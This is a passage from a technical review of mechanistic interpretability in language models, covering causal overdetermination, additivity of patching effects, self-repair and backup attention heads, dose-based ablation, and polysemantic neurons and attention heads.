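Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these failures to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. In an example of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. In a related case, *preemption*, one cause acts first and a second would take its place if it were absent, as backup heads do.

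Overdetermination can occur without an exact OR gate. Suppose two neurons each add 8 to the input x of a third unit, whose activation is the logistic function σ(x − 4). The activation is 0.018 with neither neuron, 0.982 with one and nearly 1 with both. Removing either neuron lowers the activation by about 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.982. A search that drops components with individual effects below 0.05 would discard both neurons.

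Mueller argues that missing a few components could matter even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds. The bottle example treats causes as all or nothing, while effects in networks come in degrees. The problem it illustrates still arises, because researchers usually apply a threshold at the end and report each component as either in the circuit or out of it.

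Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, each usually makes a measurable contribution. Chen and colleagues have since provided some evidence of such overdetermination in GPT-2 small. They searched for circuit edges by noising and again by denoising, and classed edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. Then they removed one or two edges of the same class that feed the same component.

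- For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one.
- For OR edges, removing one made little difference.
- For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The OR result is close to circular, because an edge counts as OR only if noising it alone had too little effect for the search to keep it. The comparison between one and two AND edges is better evidence, since the classification doesn't guarantee its outcome. Chen and colleagues also compared the edges with the known roles of the IOI heads. OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles. We would expect this pattern if OR edges are redundant and AND edges depend on each other.

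ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which supports the view that addition is the main pattern. The number of gates of each kind is less informative because it depends on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of edge, while methods that rank or optimise edges by their separate effects found far fewer OR edges. The boundaries between the classes also depend on how many edges the researcher keeps in each search.

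### Causal chains that break

Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C, so causal dependence is not always *transitive*. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

Even when effects are additive, A can affect B and B can affect Y without A affecting Y. For example, let B = A and Y = B − A, which are linear equations with no interaction terms. Raising A raises B, and raising B alone raises Y, but raising A leaves Y unchanged because its direct effect on Y cancels its effect through B.

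Mueller describes a condition under which A affects C if A affects B and B affects C. A must be able to produce every value of B, and every path from A to C must pass through B. A single head or neuron in a transformer rarely meets this condition, because the residual stream provides other paths. The entire residual stream at some layer might meet it, because no path bypasses the stream, but patching the entire stream can't show which head mattered.

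Researchers should therefore read each edge of a circuit as a local claim, and test separately whether the first component in a chain affects the last. They may also miss useful steps if they keep only components that affect the final answer. Earlier researchers had found a feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps it continue numbered lists, but nothing in their circuit led into this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the metric. The new circuit had early features that respond to particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. It also contained features for citations, which happened to be common in the test data, so a search for local causes can also find irrelevant features.

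### How far simple addition works

The main argument for additivity is that the residual stream is a sum, and the model converts that sum into logits almost linearly. Heimersheim and Nanda report from experience that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference has the same effect in every context, at least by that measure.

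A component that adds a fixed amount to the logit difference doesn't have a constant effect on probability. With two possible answers, adding 2 to a logit difference of −1 raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, but adding 2 to a logit difference of 4 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Some apparent interactions between components therefore come from the choice of metric, and using logit differences removes them. The IOI results are already in logit differences, so the metric doesn't explain those results.

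*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) gives the strongest evidence that adding up the effects of components can predict a model's output well. Shah and colleagues removed random sets of components from image classifiers and fitted one score per component, so that the sum of the scores predicted the output. They then tested the sums on new random sets. In their smallest network, with 2,306 components, they removed 10% at a time and used 50,000 random sets for each image. The predictions correlated strongly with the measured outputs, even though the researchers had expected components to interact in highly non-linear ways.

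This is weaker support for ordinary patching than it may appear. Patching studies usually report scores from removing each component alone, and those predicted less well than the fitted scores, which average a component's effect over many partly damaged networks. Random sets also rarely test a particular combination of components. If a researcher removes 10% of the components each time, a given pair disappears together in only about 1% of the sets, and a given trio in about 0.1%. The overall fit could therefore be good even if a few small groups were completely redundant. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so predictions that were all double the true values would still get a perfect score.

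In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared additive models with models that include interactions. When they masked random parts of the input to several models, the additive model stopped improving with more data, while the one with interactions kept improving. They also removed attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered exam questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers, and taking interactions into account let them remove more heads than the additive model did.

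Ignoring interactions can do little harm when choosing components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) trained a method to rank heads by their effects in sets rather than alone, and tested it on five tasks in three models. One score, with a maximum of 1, measured how much removing the top-ranked heads damaged performance on the task. The new method averaged 0.65 with one group of settings per model, and ranking heads by their separate noising effects averaged 0.64. On a score that also penalised damage to other tasks, the difference was larger in the worst case, at 0.21 compared with 0.12. Separate effects can therefore help identify which heads matter even when they poorly predict the effect of removing several heads together.

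### Interactions as evidence

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should study interaction terms rather than try to eliminate them. PIE and INT together distinguish many of the IOI heads by role. The name-movers have a large positive PIE and a negative INT. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. The negative name-movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. Reporting only NIE would lose this information.

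The argument is sound up to a point, since INT takes little compute to measure and shows when a component's importance depends on context. Inferring the component's role from INT is much harder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the patterns because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups with different functions, partly by removing whole groups at once. They warn that researchers can't assume such groups exist in other models and tasks. If each head does a little of several jobs, its INT will mix several relationships and may have no clear meaning.

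Even in the IOI circuit, a single head's INT is ambiguous. Duplicate-token heads and negative name-movers both have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs, which only joint interventions revealed. The overlap between MLP1 and MLP2 in the Greater-Than task is a more independent success, because earlier work had not tested those pairs and the result held with two kinds of replacement value. Showing this overlap also required removing the blocks together. INT is therefore more useful for deciding which combinations to test than for replacing those tests.

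### A test of additivity for a given task

Additivity is a claim about particular components, prompts, replacement values and an output metric, so a test has to fix all of these in advance, along with the sets of components it covers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the score from a patching evaluation as an average over a chosen population of interventions. A result for random pairs of components may not apply to whole circuits.

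The first step is to measure PIE and NIE for each component on each prompt. This takes two ordinary runs per prompt, plus two patched runs per component. A large INT shows that the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. A small INT does not establish additivity, because interactions with different components can cancel. For example, if Y = AB − AC and A, B and C all go from 0 to 1, then A has a PIE, an NIE and an INT of zero, even though B and C have no effect on Y when A is 0.

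The second step is to change sets of components together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects:

error(S) = |Δ(S) − Σ NIE(i)| / |Δ(S)|

where the sum covers every component i in S. If Δ(S) is close to zero, the absolute difference is a better measure. For the results in GPT-2 small, this gives:

| Set | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP1 and MLP2, Greater-Than | 0.891 | 1.107 | 20% |
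| The 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 5.66 | 4.75 | 19% |
| The IOI circuit and the other 118 heads, as two groups | 6.19 | 3.68 | 68% |

The sets of components should include random sets, pairs that seem to do the same job, pairs in which one component feeds the other, and the whole circuit. Random sets would rarely include all of a small redundant group, and opposite interactions can cancel when the whole circuit is tested. Errors can also cancel across prompts, so researchers should calculate the error on each prompt before averaging. They should also repeat the test by denoising, because effects can add up in one direction and not in the other.

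A small error for nearly all of these sets, on prompts not used to choose the components, would support additivity. How small the error must be depends on the use. An error of 20% may be acceptable for ranking heads, but not for predicting whether a model will still give the right answer with a circuit removed. If the simple sums fail, a researcher can fit one score per component, as Shah and colleagues did, and report how much of the variation across new sets the fitted sums explain. A good fit would support the claim that components have stable average effects over those sets, which is weaker than the claim that their individually measured effects add up.

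## Whether other components keep their roles when one is removed

Removing a component changes the input to later components. Some of them may then contribute more to the right answer, or work against it less, so the output falls by less than the removed component contributed. Researchers call this *self-repair*. It conflicts with the stable-roles assumption that the rest of the network keeps contributing what it did before.

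### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name-movers in GPT-2 small. They removed the ones they knew about and were surprised that the model could still do the task. They repeated their search in the damaged model and labelled the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output *backup name-movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name-movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

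Dropout can't fully explain self-repair, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they calculated its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then measured how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

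When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed substantially more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The lost direct effect and the later layers' response were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLP blocks.

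McGrath and colleagues describe two toy mechanisms that could hide the loss of a component. In *erasure*, a later part subtracts some of what an earlier part adds. If the earlier part adds 1 and the later part always subtracts 70% of that, the output is 0.3. Removing the earlier part lowers the output by only 0.3, because the later part then has nothing to subtract. In the other mechanism, the later part contributes nothing while the earlier part works, and supplies the missing amount when the earlier part fails. This requires something like a switch, unlike erasure, which needs only one fixed, linear rule.

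Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and in several families of models, removing one attention head at a time. They defined it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, even on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. It was only partial on average, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

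One mechanism they identified is layer normalisation. Let S be the scale by which the model divides the residual stream before the ablation, and S′ the scale afterwards. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S/S′ is above 1 and everything left in the stream is scaled up. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.51 drop, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as rough.

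They also found erasure in individual neurons. When they removed one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP block restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For a head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

### Ablation as a dose

A single ablation cannot show whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion to the amount of signal removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied that amount. They asked four language models whether a statement was true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

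Ahmad and colleagues assign a *dose* to any value v that a researcher might write into a core neuron:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the information that distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

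Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so m is 4 and Δ is −2. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4, far beyond a full reversal. If the activations were 1 and −1 instead, the same ablation would be a dose of 0. A researcher who ablates a component the same way on every prompt may therefore be giving each prompt a different dose. This could explain some of the variation in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, but Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun them.

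They then measured how much later units contributed at each dose. Most of these units were neurons, and the rest were directions in the output of attention heads or MLP blocks. They held the core at the chosen dose, swapped the unit's activation for its value on the partner statement under a mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. They found that a unit's contribution E changed roughly linearly:

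E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is negative for units that oppose the core, called counterweights, and positive for units that reinforce it. For one neuron in Mistral, the intercept is about −0.39 and the slope about −0.40. The neuron therefore lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at a dose of 0, while at a dose of −1 its contribution is close to zero. If an ablation happened to give a dose of 0, the neuron would appear to contribute an extra 0.40, even though its intercept and slope had not changed.

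| Model | Units tested | Reliable slope | Opposing / reinforcing | Held-out R² | Correlation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 / 0 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 / 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 / 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 / 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 / 16 | | |

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The held-out R² is the share of the variation at these new doses that the lines explained. The last column shows how well the weights alone predicted the size of the slopes, based on how closely the direction a core neuron writes matched the directions each later unit reads. Closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes. But the match predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the size of the slope, and it could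 not show whether the unit opposed or reinforced the core.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, changing the name-movers L9H9 and L9H6. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where this change can affect them. Seven followed the linear pattern, all with negative slopes. The negative name-mover L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Two other heads hardly responded. The last, L11H10, responded nonlinearly, but its response became linear once they also controlled L10H7.

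The results are good evidence against a sharp switch at some fixed level of damage, but weaker evidence for a straight line. The 68 units passed a test for a nonzero slope, not for linearity. At the held-out doses, which lay between the fitted ones, a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the squared error of a straight line. Beyond a full reversal, the responses levelled off. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted averages over about 500 pairs of statements, which could look smooth even if a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair.

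The main limit is scope, since the four large models performed only one task and the researchers read the verdict at only one token. They also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units.

Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation is too strong. In the units they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. But they swapped activations instead of deleting them, which need not shrink the stream, and they accept that normalisation matters when researchers delete a component. A negative slope means only that a unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens. The unit may still favour the right verdict in the intact model, as does one of the 52 opposing units, in Mistral's attention layers, which adds about 0.22 to the margin for that verdict.

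### Two kinds of backup head

Only some of the backup name-movers respond when the name-movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's noising effect with the name-movers in place and again after removing them. The effect hardly changed for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name-movers. The table lists their results alongside the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues, where a more negative slope means a stronger response.

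| Head | Noising effect with name-movers present | Noising effect with name-movers removed | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10, L10H1 | – | changes by at most 0.02 | −0.018, −0.004 |
| L9H0 | – | changes by at most 0.02 | out of reach |
| L10H6, L11H9 | – | rises by 0.10, 0.07 | −0.012, −0.018 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.084 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H7 (negative name-mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 | −0.886 |

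The two studies used different interventions, but the same three heads change most in both, in the same order. The slopes for L10H1 and L10H6 are too small to distinguish from zero.

L9H0 could not have taken over from the name-movers. Two of the three name-movers are in its own layer and the other is in the next layer, so removing them cannot change its output. It counts as a backup because Wang and colleagues selected heads by their influence after the removal, not by how much that influence had grown. "Backup head" therefore covers some heads that contribute more when the name-movers are gone and others that were already copying names.

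As a group, the eight backup heads do compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name-movers, and the margin for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by another 0.57. The backup heads were already helping before the removal, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposing the right answer.

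The backup heads' response depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their effects grew after the name-mover heads were removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. They then removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, and this figure fell to 40%, below chance. Self-repair on this task is therefore not just a general reaction to damage.

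### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair restores less of the loss in larger models, at least on the IOI task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models. They split the recovery into three parts:

- a reduction in the work of copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, as the negative name-movers do
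- the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks
- the change in normalisation

They also held some of the responding heads at their normal outputs to see how much the response mattered. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, in logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of the removed heads | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in the margin, other heads free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
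| Fall with the backup heads held at normal outputs | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with backup and copy-suppression heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the 410M model, removing heads that supplied 0.80 logits slightly improved the answer. When both groups of responding heads were held fixed, the same removal caused nearly the full expected loss. Copy-suppression explains much of the difference between the 410M and 12B models. It lowers the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the intact 12B model, so the 12B model has less suppression to lift when heads are removed.

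In the larger model, the contributions of the other attention heads rose by only 0.07 logits in total, but preventing the selected backup heads from responding increased the damage by 0.30. The small total is therefore not evidence that the heads kept their roles. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in opposite directions may partly cancel, though they have not tested this. A researcher who measures only the total response could miss substantial changes in individual heads.

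### Whether self-repair violates modularity

Self-repair is consistent with modularity in the basic sense, because the weights stay fixed and each later component still computes the same function. In the erasure example, the later part subtracts 70% of whatever the earlier part supplies, before and after the removal.

Ablation studies need a form of the stable-roles assumption in which the other components' contributions stay the same, and self-repair violates it. In GPT-2 small, the direct contribution of the backup heads nearly tripled after the ablation. This increase did not come from an error in the intervention, and a more precise ablation would not prevent it.

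Researchers could instead define a role as a rule rather than an amount. A backup head's role might be "copy the name unless an earlier head has already done so", which would not change when the name-movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda offer some support for this. They observed the backup heads moving names in ordinary text, and found that these heads also began moving names in the IOI task when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. They suggest that both groups of heads may respond to a signal that the name has not yet been moved.

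Describing a component's role as a conditional rule makes the role stable, but it can also make the modularity assumption impossible to refute, because any response could be described afterward as part of the rule. To avoid this, the rule has to predict responses that weren't used to write it. The slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured do this within a limited range, since they predict a unit's contribution at doses not used in the fit. For most heads and neurons, nobody has written down such a rule, so their measured contributions apply only to the network state in which they were measured.

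### From ablation to necessity

If removing a component does not impair a behaviour, the component is unnecessary in the sense that the rest of the network can still produce the behaviour. This is true of the name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M, but they still supply 0.80 logits of the margin in the intact model. Measuring their contribution requires keeping the responding heads' activations at their normal values. This assumes free recombination, because the network must process a mixture of normal and altered activations.

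Better measurements of the intact network cannot always show whether a component is a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. Only removing the primary component first reveals the difference. A researcher who removes components one at a time and finds no effect can therefore conclude that each is unnecessary while the others are present, but not that the model would still work with several of them removed at once.

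Wang and colleagues built this dependence into their tests. Their *minimality* test counts a head as needed if removing it changes performance after some other set of heads has been removed. Their *completeness* test requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly after losing the same heads, for every possible set. Checking every set would take far too long, so they searched for sets that made the two differ. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced only small differences, but a targeted search found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out some of what the model can do after losing heads, even though it includes the backup heads.

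Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one usually stands out even if ablation underestimates its effect. With 70% repair, for example, a component that contributes 2 logits still has a measured effect of 0.6 logits. This argument works for ordinary text, where repair is partial on average, but it is weaker for the narrow tasks in most circuit studies. Repair on such a task can be complete, as in Pythia-410M, a possibility Rushing and Nanda acknowledge. If repair differs between components, it can also change how they rank near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

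A large drop in the output is better evidence that a component is necessary, because it shows that the rest of the network did not make up for the loss on those prompts. But later components sometimes also do worse after an ablation, so the size of the drop does not measure the removed component's contribution alone.

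## Whether heads, neurons and learned features have one function

Patching replaces everything a component carries, but the measured effect reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Suppose a head tracks both which name a sentence repeats and whether the text is formal. Patching between prompts that differ only in their names won't reveal that the head also tracks formality. Removing the head to stop the model from tracking names will then also change how the model handles formality. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about ablation, which can show that such a head matters but not which function it serves.

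A component's "function" can mean the inputs that activate it, the information it writes into the residual stream, or the behaviours that depend on it. A neuron in an MLP block adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so it always writes along the same line. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, and the mixture depends on which tokens it attends to, so heads have much more capacity than neurons to perform several functions.

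### How superposition produces polysemantic neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the basic set-up. A layer with m neurons has to store d features, where d is larger than m. Its activations are

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

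Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is the direction that represents it. A decoder then estimates every feature's value from h.

Take the smallest case, one neuron and two features. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can store both as h = f₁ − f₂ and read them back with

estimate of f₁ = max(0, h)

estimate of f₂ = max(0, −h)

If at most one feature is present, both estimates are right. If both are present, h is 0 and both estimates are wrong by 1. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store f₁ alone and always guess the average, p, for f₂, which gives an error of p(1 − p). Sharing the neuron is better when

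2p² < p(1 − p), that is, when p < 1/3

At p = 0.01, sharing a neuron reduces the error about 50-fold. Sparsity favours superposition because rare features are seldom active at the same time. For the same reason, it is better to pair features that seldom occur together, which may be why the features that share a neuron can look unrelated.

The ReLU function, max(0, ·), is essential because it discards negative values, so the presence of f₂ alone does not produce a false reading of f₁. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear decoder would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features were.

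In this example the neuron is polysemantic, but each sign of its activation represents only one feature. This is not always true. If three features share two neurons and their directions are 120 degrees apart, the first neuron's activation is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, so its negative values represent two features.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without being in superposition. The AND network used to illustrate distributed alignment search had two polysemantic neurons but only two features, stored in perpendicular directions that were rotated away from the neurons. Such a rotation is less likely inside an MLP block, which applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and so encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

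### Attention heads with several jobs

The broadest count of what heads do comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each layer of GPT-2 small, they joined the outputs of all 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it. Each learned feature has a direction in this space, which splits into 12 slices, one per head. If dᵢₖ is the slice of feature i that belongs to head k, the head's share of the feature is

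share = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a slice. They then inspected by hand the ten features with the largest share for each of the 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Heads in the first few layers mostly had features for single words, word pairs and other syntax, while those in the middle layers had more abstract ones, such as families of related verbs.

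A slice's length shows only how strongly the SAE associates a feature with a head, so this count does not test causal role. The count also depends on how broadly one describes a job. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "the next word is *board*, because it followed this word last time", each for a different word. A head that wrote only these features would have hundreds of features but one job, induction. A narrower description can also separate heads that seem to do the same thing. Some of GPT-2 small's induction heads mainly continue long repeated passages, while others respond to short ones.

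Case studies are more precise but cover few heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites 2023 work by Janiak and colleagues, who found a head in a four-layer transformer that had different functions in different contexts.

### The same heads in different tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to find the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 medium, keeping the most important 2% of heads at each stage. One task was IOI. In the other, *Colored Objects*, a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. Two random sets of heads the same sizes as these circuits, drawn from the model's 384, would share about two.

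Both circuits begin with duplicate-token and induction heads and end with mover heads, but they differ in the middle. IOI uses inhibition heads to direct the movers away from the wrong name. Colored Objects instead uses three *content-gatherer* heads, which collect information about the question and direct the movers towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

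The inhibition heads show why a head's effect on one task is a poor predictor of its effect on another. They are central to IOI but slightly hurt performance in Colored Objects, where patching in other activations improved the logit difference by about 1–3%. They still attended to colours and suppressed them, but spread this suppression over all the options, including the correct one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads from the inactive part of the circuit to behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit.

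This is good evidence that some heads perform the same general function in several tasks. A researcher who had studied only IOI might have called the movers "name" heads, but they also copy colours. However, Merullo and colleagues chose the second task because they expected it to need a similar process. They note that the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit, so the overlap of 25 heads is not typical of task pairs in general.

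Results from larger models also suggest that some heads have more than one function, though few studies test function directly. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) studied EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models by forcing individual heads to attend to chosen relations between words and checking whether translation improved. Many heads had specific functions, but a few, including one in the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, helped with different relations, language pairs and grammatical problems. *Retrieval heads*, which find and copy information from earlier in the text, also affect more than copying. According to *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that masking the 50 most influential retrieval heads lowered performance on step-by-step reasoning tasks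 by up to 50%. A developer who disabled such heads to stop a model from repeating private text might therefore damage its reasoning.

*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for their importance to eight kinds of reasoning step, including retrieval, calculation and logical inference. Fewer than 7% of heads scored above 0.001, which shows that few heads matter much for these steps. One head could still be important for several steps, so the result does not establish that each important head has only one function.

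*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B direct their attention, using 102,400 queries from four novels. It excluded attention to *sinks*, which are tokens that absorb attention a head does not otherwise use. For the median head, the most common pattern accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Almost every head therefore mixes several patterns of attention, but a head can attend to many places while performing one function, and large attention weights may have little effect on the output.

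*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests that each head performs more functions in larger models. The GPT-2 and Mistral counts cannot show whether this is true, because one is based on what heads write and the other on where they attend.

### New evidence on neurons

By 2023 many researchers had stopped treating single neurons as useful units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because so many are polysemantic. In the small language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

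Several studies from 2026 reopened the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for the neurons behind a grammatical task. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, estimated how many functions neurons have. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a technical companion in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). Later that month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported work at Anthropic on what neurons write.

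| Study | What it measured | Result | Does it test causal role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | neurons needed to match a verb to its subject in Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 | yes, on this task |
| Cammarata | jobs per neuron "pole" in Qwen3-32B | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood | apparently not |
| Tigges and colleagues | distinct ways in which circuits use a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | most neurons have one, or one that dominates | partly, through attribution and ablation |
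| Shone and Dunlap | unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at once | about 1% or fewer of sampled cases | partly, by switching neurons off |

Arora and colleagues used incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 others. Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the rest to their average activations preserved almost the whole logit difference, and ablating those 200 removed almost all of it. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the 200 may include repeats because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two. This behaviour therefore depends on few neurons, but those neurons could still have other functions in other sentences.

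Circuits built from neurons inside the MLP block were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from individual positions in the block's output, which earlier comparisons had used. The output has no nonlinear function to align features with single positions. Some of the earlier pessimism about "neurons" therefore came from studying output positions instead of the neurons inside the block.

In current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or *pole*, separately to get the 90% figure. This separation is reasonable for a patch on one token if the activation keeps its sign, since only one pole is involved, but ablating the neuron across many texts removes both poles. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main function for each pole, and those two functions might still be unrelated.

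The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata warns that it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with decisions such as whether to group similar idioms in two languages. He describes one neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Because his caveats are about when neurons activate, the audit probably judged activations and not the effects of interventions. He calls the audit preliminary and cautions against treating the number as precise.

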